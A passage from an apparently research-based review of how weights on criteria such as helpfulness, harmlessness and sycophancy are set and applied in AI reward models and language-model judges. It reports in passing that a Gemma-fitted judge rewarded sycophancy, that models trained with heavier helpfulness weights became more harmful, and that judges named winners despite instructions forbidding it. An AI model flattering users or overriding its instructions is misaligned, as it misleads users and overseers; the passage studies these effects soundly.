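The fitted weights didn't always agree with the constitution. The constitution discourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, but the weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, meaning that this judge rewarded it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Because sycophancy was scored separately, the researchers could see the problem and correct it by declaring a penalty that reflected what the developers wanted.

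The researchers also raised the weights on four helpfulness criteria without changing the others. They used standard deviations of the original reward as the unit for the increase, which makes the steps more comparable between models. For each of 1,000 harmful requests, they used the new weights to select the best response from a small pool that included the original answers, a less specific version of the more harmful answer, and a refusal. They then trained the models on the selected responses.

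As the weight on helpfulness rose, the trained models became more helpful but also more harmful, including on types of harmful request that were absent from training. The weights on harm hadn't changed, but each harm criterion now counted for less relative to helpfulness, and the researchers had deliberately chosen requests for which the more helpful answer was less safe. Changing the weight on political leaning had little effect on harmfulness.

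### Training with declared weights

Some methods apply the weights without scoring responses. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, each pair of responses has one label for the more helpful response and another for the more harmless one. Training raises the odds of the preferred response over the other, relative to a starting model. Each objective has its own loss, a number that training is designed to reduce, and the weights apply to these losses.

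Weights have a different meaning here from the one they have in an additive model of scores. Suppose the objectives disagree about a pair. Let *p* be the trained model's implied probability that the more helpful response is better, and *w* the weight on helpfulness. In the basic form of the method, the combined loss for the pair is

$$-w \log p - (1-w) \log (1-p)$$

which is lowest at *p* = *w*. A weight of 0.8 therefore trains the model towards a probability of 80 percent for the more helpful response. It makes no difference whether that response is slightly less safe or extremely dangerous, because the labels record only which response won. With equal weights, the best value is 50 percent, which leaves the odds between the two responses as they were in the starting model. Equal weights thus teach the model nothing about such a pair, at least when it can treat each pair separately.

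The training procedure can also distort the declared weights. One technique adds a correction that protects whichever objective is improving least. In a small worked example with declared weights of 0.05 and 0.95, the correction gave the first objective a weight of 0.69. Chen and colleagues prevent this by limiting each objective's weight in the correction to its declared weight. After 100 steps, the loss under the declared weights was 0.27 without the limit, 0.22 with it, and 0.20 with no correction, so even the limited correction slightly increased this loss.

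Two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions, illustrate the effect of the weights. One had weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, and the other had 0.5 on each. Both declined a request for an explicit sex scene, but only the equally weighted version offered to write a romantic scene about the characters and their emotions instead.

The difference was smaller for a harmless request. A user had accidentally kicked a classmate and pretended nothing had happened. Both versions advised the user to apologise, listen and be more careful. The researchers describe the 0.8 version as more cautious and the 0.5 version as more encouraging, though the 0.5 version also told the user that accidentally kicking someone "is never the right thing to do". These two selected examples illustrate possible effects of the weights but don't measure them.

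The same weights can also lead to different behaviour under different training methods. Chen and colleagues weighted helpfulness at 0.8 and harmlessness at 0.2 in three versions of a Gemma model and asked each for slang used to describe adult films. The version trained with their own method declined to give a glossary and instead discussed genres, film analysis and legal context. The two versions trained with other methods listed explicit terms.

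## Language models as judges and as setters of weights

Developers often have a language model judge responses because paying people to do it is slower and more expensive. In rubric scoring, the language model checks a response against one criterion at a time and answers 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The additive model then combines the answers into a score. If a developer counts the passes, each of the K criteria has a weight of 1/K, whether or not anyone intended that.

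*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes equal weighting as common in rubric scoring and gives two examples of how it goes wrong. In the first, a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France loses to a wrong one that has a heading and a friendly closing. In the second, which is another case of the splitting problem, a response that explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours loses to a less informative one because the latter's recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

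### Judges told to withhold a verdict

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether a judge applies weights that its instructions don't specify. The benchmark consists of simple generated tasks, such as addition and unit conversion, with five pass/fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In one pair of responses, both correctly say that 66 is larger than 11, but one omits a required fact and the other exceeds the word limit.

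In the main test, the models received a list of five entries, each stating whether a criterion favored A, B or neither. They did not receive the responses or the names of the criteria. The instructions were to apply the strict Pareto rule, to answer "underdetermined" in a conflict, and not to use weights, priorities or a majority vote.

Six open-weight models answered the test without first writing out their reasoning. All six were right on all 2,855 pairs without a conflict. In the 1,345 conflicts, GLM-4-9B still named a winner 81 percent of the time, Mistral-Small-24B 9 percent, and the other four models between 10 and 26 percent.

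Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B. The models picked the same response both times in only 577 cases, about a quarter of those in which they had named a winner in the original order. In all 577, they picked the response that was ahead on more criteria, which equal weights also select. In 518 of the conflicts, each response was ahead on the same number of criteria, so equal weights give a tie, and no model picked the same response both times in any of these.

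Many of the other choices reflected the position of the responses. GLM-4-9B chose whichever response was labeled A in 766 of the conflicts, which explains most of its high rate.

Pan and colleagues caution that the majority pattern describes the models' output and does not identify an internal weighting. Other weights could produce many of the same choices. For example, when four criteria favor one response and the fifth favors the other, the majority wins under any weights that give the fifth criterion less than half of the total.

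Equal weights are also hard to criticise in this test because the entries had no names. A judge who had to choose would reach the same majority rule by the principle of insufficient reason, but the models should have declined to choose.

Reasoning almost eliminated that mistake. In a second experiment, three models judged all 243 possible lists of five entries, in both orders and in three notations. They named a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgements of conflicts with reasoning enabled, and in 2,075 with it disabled.

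The notation also made a large difference when reasoning was off, even though the rule and the information were the same each time. Qwen3-8B named a winner in 79 percent of conflicts when the entries were words, 28 percent when they were the numbers 1, 0 and −1, and 8 percent when they were in a table.

### Judges left to settle the trade-off

Developers don't usually tell a judge to withhold a verdict. When Pan and colleagues asked the six models only which response was better overall, and allowed ties, the models named a winner in 97 to 100 percent of 849 conflicts.

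GPT-6.1-sol, a commercial reasoning model, named a winner less often. It was given the full text of 200 pairs with a conflict, each in both orders. When the instructions stated the strict Pareto rule, it never named a winner. When they left the trade-off open and asked for an assessment of each criterion and an overall verdict, it named one in 176 of 400 presentations (44 percent). Because the required output also changed, the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

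The model named a winner much more often when one response was ahead on more criteria:

| Criteria favoring each response | Presentations | Winner named |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers (1–1 or 2–2) | 172 | 6% |
| 2–1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3–2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3–1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4–1 | 24 | 96% |

In the uneven splits, every winner GPT-6.1-sol named was favored by the majority of criteria. This is better evidence of a default to equal weights than the test with unnamed entries, because the model knew what the criteria were, and few people would consider using a required word as important as answering correctly. But the model could also decline to choose, and it may have done so whenever the majority seemed to favor the wrong response.

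No instruction here prohibited naming a winner, but GPT-6.1-sol gave no basis for resolving the conflict in 119 of the 176 cases. In 33 others, it explained that more criteria favored the winner.

The model gave a reason more often when it judged real responses from MultiPref. It named a winner in 36 of the 37 conflicts it reported, and stated a priority or another reason in 29 of them. On the 23 pairs where all four human raters saw the same conflict, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations, even with the strict Pareto rule in its instructions. It did so because its own scores showed no conflict. A judge can therefore remove a trade-off when it scores the criteria, before any weights are applied.

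Researchers can also study a judge's priorities by fitting weights to many of its choices. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. They then fitted weights to each model's overall choices. The weights from two halves of a model's data were very similar (reliability of at least 0.91), but the average correlation between different models' weights was only 0.61.

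The judges therefore don't seem to share a default of equal weights. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, while Gemma-4-31B put following instructions ahead of correctness. These weights, like people's, are statistical summaries, and Cao and colleagues say the weights describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation.

Part of the disagreement also comes from how judges assess the attributes. Among 19 judges without severe position bias, pairs of judges that chose different winners agreed on 86 percent of the attribute comparisons, but on only 66 percent of those about the correctness of the final answer.

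These results suggest that the effect of leaving weights out of a rubric depends on what combines the criteria. A program that counts passes gives every criterion equal weight, but when a language model gives an overall verdict, the weights depend on the model.

### Asking a model which criterion matters more

A developer can also use a language model to set the weights. The simplest way is to give it the whole rubric and request a number for each criterion. Yang and colleagues instead have a model compare every pair of criteria. Given the user's prompt and the rubric, the model picks which of the two should carry more weight, or neither. They run each comparison twice, once in each order, and count a preference only if the two answers agree.

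The answers go into a comparison matrix. If criterion *i* is more important than criterion *j*, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is a fixed ratio α, and the opposite entry is 1/α. Every other entry is 1.

Suppose a rubric for the question about France has three criteria: the answer is correct, it has a heading, and it has a friendly closing. Correctness is more important than the other two, which are equally important. With α = 3, the matrix is

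$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 3 \\ 1/3 & 1 & 1 \\ 1/3 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have these ratios. A correct answer without the extras scores 0.6, and a wrong answer with both extras scores 0.4. With equal weights, the wrong answer would win by 0.67 to 0.33. With α = 2, the answers would tie, so the choice of α can decide which answer wins.

Often no weights fit every entry. The method then takes the principal eigenvector of the matrix, as the AHP does. These are the weights that satisfy

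$$A w = \lambda w$$

for the largest possible λ. If all the comparisons fit together, λ equals the number of criteria, K. Otherwise it is larger, and the consistency index measures the excess:

$$\text{CI} = \frac{\lambda - K}{K - 1}$$

Yang and colleagues divide this index by its average for random matrices of the same size. If the result exceeds a threshold, the model repeats all the comparisons with access to its earlier answers and reasons. The new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

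With α = 2, a complete ranking of three criteria gives weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20 and an index of 0.03. The index is above zero because the matrix sets the ratio of the first criterion to the third at 2, while two steps of a factor of two would make it 4. If the answers form a cycle, in which the first criterion is preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, the index rises to 0.25 and every weight is a third.

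Equal weights can therefore mean that the model's answers rate the criteria as equally important, depend on the display order, or contradict one another. The model supplies only a ranking of the criteria, and the researchers decide how unequal the weights should be. With α = 9, the same complete ranking gives weights of 0.78, 0.18 and 0.04.

### How well the weights predict preferences

Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six benchmarks made up of pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. A method is right if it gives the preferred response the higher score, and a tie counts as half right. GPT-4.1 set the weights, and every method used the same criteria and pass/fail answers. The table also includes two reduced versions of the method. One makes all the comparisons in a single query for each display order, and the other skips the consistency check.

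| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights requested directly | All comparisons in one query | Separate comparisons, no check | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.592 | 0.607 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.758 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
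| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.762 |

Weights requested directly beat equal weights by only 0.2 percentage points on average and did worse on two of the six benchmarks. The full method gained 2.6 points on average, compared with 0.9 for the version with one query and 1.9 for the version without the consistency check, so most of the improvement seems to come from asking about each pair separately.

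The comparison with direct weights may exaggerate the effect of the format. The instructions for the pairwise questions include a lot of advice, for example that explicit requirements in the prompt outrank general quality and that duplicates deserve less weight. The paper doesn't print the instructions for direct weights, which may have included less advice. Direct weights also improved when the researchers averaged several sets from the same model, beating equal weights by an average of 1.5 points.

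Another method in the comparison only reduces the weight of criteria whose results are correlated, regardless of their importance. It gained 1.7 points over equal weights. Much of the damage from equal weighting on these benchmarks may therefore come from counting overlapping criteria more than once rather than from treating minor criteria as important.

Yang and colleagues selected α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. If they based the selection on the same accuracy figures they report, the results favor their method. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because every α they tested from 2 upward beat the correlation method on average over four of the benchmarks. Unequal weights can also break ties, which are common when a program counts passes, and some of the gain could come from that.

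Accuracy on JudgeBench depended more on which model checked the criteria than on how the criteria were weighted. With equal weights, it ranged from 0.589 to 0.802 across five checking models. Using pairwise weights instead changed accuracy by 1 to 3 points for the same models. A developer with a weak checker would probably gain more by replacing it than by improving the weights.

The pairwise method also takes more computation. Weighting ten criteria takes 90 questions, and a repeat round doubles that. On RubricBench, GPT-4.1 processed about 40,000 tokens (pieces of text) per prompt to set the weights. But a developer needs to set the weights only once per prompt, however many responses are scored.

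Yang and colleagues also used the scores as rewards to train three small models. One measure of success was the rate at which a trained model's answers beat reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, with an adjustment for length:

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Pairwise weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

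Training with equal weights improved all three models, and pairwise weights improved them further. Pairwise weights also beat equal ones for every model on the two other benchmarks. However, GPT-4.1 both set the pairwise weights and judged the trained models' answers. Training could therefore have fitted the models to any biases GPT-4.1 has, in which case the results would overstate the benefit to users.

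### Dependency trees and human rankings

In an earlier comparison, *TOWER* (Ziems, Zhang and Jiang, 2024) used human rankings of importance as the standard. It used InFoBench, a set of 500 instructions with 2,250 yes-or-no questions about whether a response meets each requirement. InFoBench's usual score is the percentage of requirements met, so all requirements have equal weight.

Ziems and colleagues separately asked GPT-4-Turbo to score the importance of each requirement from 1 to 5, to rank the requirements, and to arrange them in a tree according to how they depend on one another. For example, "Is the text a letter?" comes above "Is the letter warm and supportive?" In the tree, a requirement's weight is 1 divided by its level, so the first level gets 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3.

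Four students who didn't know the project ranked the same requirements by importance. The table gives the average rank correlation of each method with the students' rankings:

| Source of the weights | Correlation with the students |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | −0.02 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, ranking | 0.13 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, scores from 1 to 5 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, tree | 0.72 |
| Other students | 0.74 |

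The instructions for the best format, the tree, asked about dependence between requirements and didn't mention importance. This suggests that the students considered a requirement important when others depended on it. For example, a response has to be a letter before it can be a warm letter. The researchers tried several prompts for the tree, so part of its lead over the other two formats may be due to the extra effort.

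The rank correlation for equal weights means little because equal weights have no order, so the result depends on how the analyst breaks the ties. The tree's high figure doesn't show that 1, 1/2 and 1/3 are good weights, because a rank correlation reflects only their order.

In a second test, people compared pairs of answers chosen because their scores differed most between the tree weights and equal weights. Their choices matched the tree weights 68 percent of the time. Ziems and colleagues also found that the choice of weights changed the ranking of AI models. Llama-3-70B came second of seven with 82.7 percent under equal weights, but dropped to fourth with 79.3 percent under the tree weights, behind GPT-3.5-Turbo.

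### Equal weights in the instructions

Researchers can also write equal weights into the instructions for a model that chooses the weights. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train image question-answering models to vary the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness from query to query. They had GPT-4o score each response on both objectives and choose one of five pairs of weights. One pair gives helpfulness all the weight and is meant for queries mainly about helpfulness. For neutral queries, the instructions assign 0.5 to each objective.

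An equal pair in this dataset is therefore the prescribed answer for a type of query, so we can't tell from the frequency of equal pairs whether GPT-4o or anyone else has a bias toward equal weights. A developer who reuses the data would adopt that prescription along with the labels.

GPT-4o's average weight on harmlessness was 0.73 for queries about sexual crimes, 0.54 for deception in personal relationships and 0.38 for discriminatory depictions. The averages near 0.5 could mean that GPT-4o often weighted the two objectives equally, or that it favored harmlessness for some queries and the other objective for others.

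Wen and colleagues then adjusted the weights based on how much GPT-4o's scores varied across the five times it scored each response. If the scores for harmlessness varied less than those for helpfulness, the adjustment could shift weight towards harmlessness. They wanted to rely more on the consistent scores and to keep the trained model from settling on a few fixed pairs of weights. But the consistency of a model's scores for an objective doesn't determine how much that objective should count. A response might consistently be scored as harmless while its helpfulness scores vary, even though the user cares only about helpfulness.

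### From models to people

People supplied the labels for ResearchQA, so its results give some information about human preferences. Equal weights predicted people's choices less accurately than pairwise weights did (0.583 against 0.612). This is evidence about equal weighting as a scoring rule for a given list of criteria. It doesn't show what weights those people would have stated, or whether those weights would have been too even. The JudgeBench labels reflect personal priorities even less, because they record which response is factually or logically correct.

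The effects of question format are harder to carry over to people. GPT-4.1 answered each initial comparison in a separate query, without seeing its other answers. A person would remember earlier answers, try to be consistent with them, and probably tire well before the ninetieth question. A person can also object that two criteria mean the same thing, whereas the pairwise method relies on its instructions to handle duplicates.

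Language models learn from human writing, so they could pick up human habits such as splitting a total evenly, but similar answers can have different causes. The models in TradeoffBench chose the majority among unnamed entries after being instructed not to, whereas a survey respondent's even split can have any of the causes discussed earlier. Violations nearly disappeared when reasoning was enabled, but this doesn't imply that people would give less equal weights if they thought for longer. The correct answer in that test followed from a stated rule, and there is no such rule for how much a person should care about safety.

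Models could still help researchers choose which formats to test on people. The pairwise question used with GPT-4.1 would be a useful addition to the experiment on AI objectives outlined earlier, because it asks only which of two objectives matters more and allows "neither". It avoids the starting numbers of SMART and swing weighting and the verbal labels of the AHP. But α sets the spread of the weights, so researchers would have to estimate it from each participant's choices between responses before they could say whether that person's weights were close to equal.
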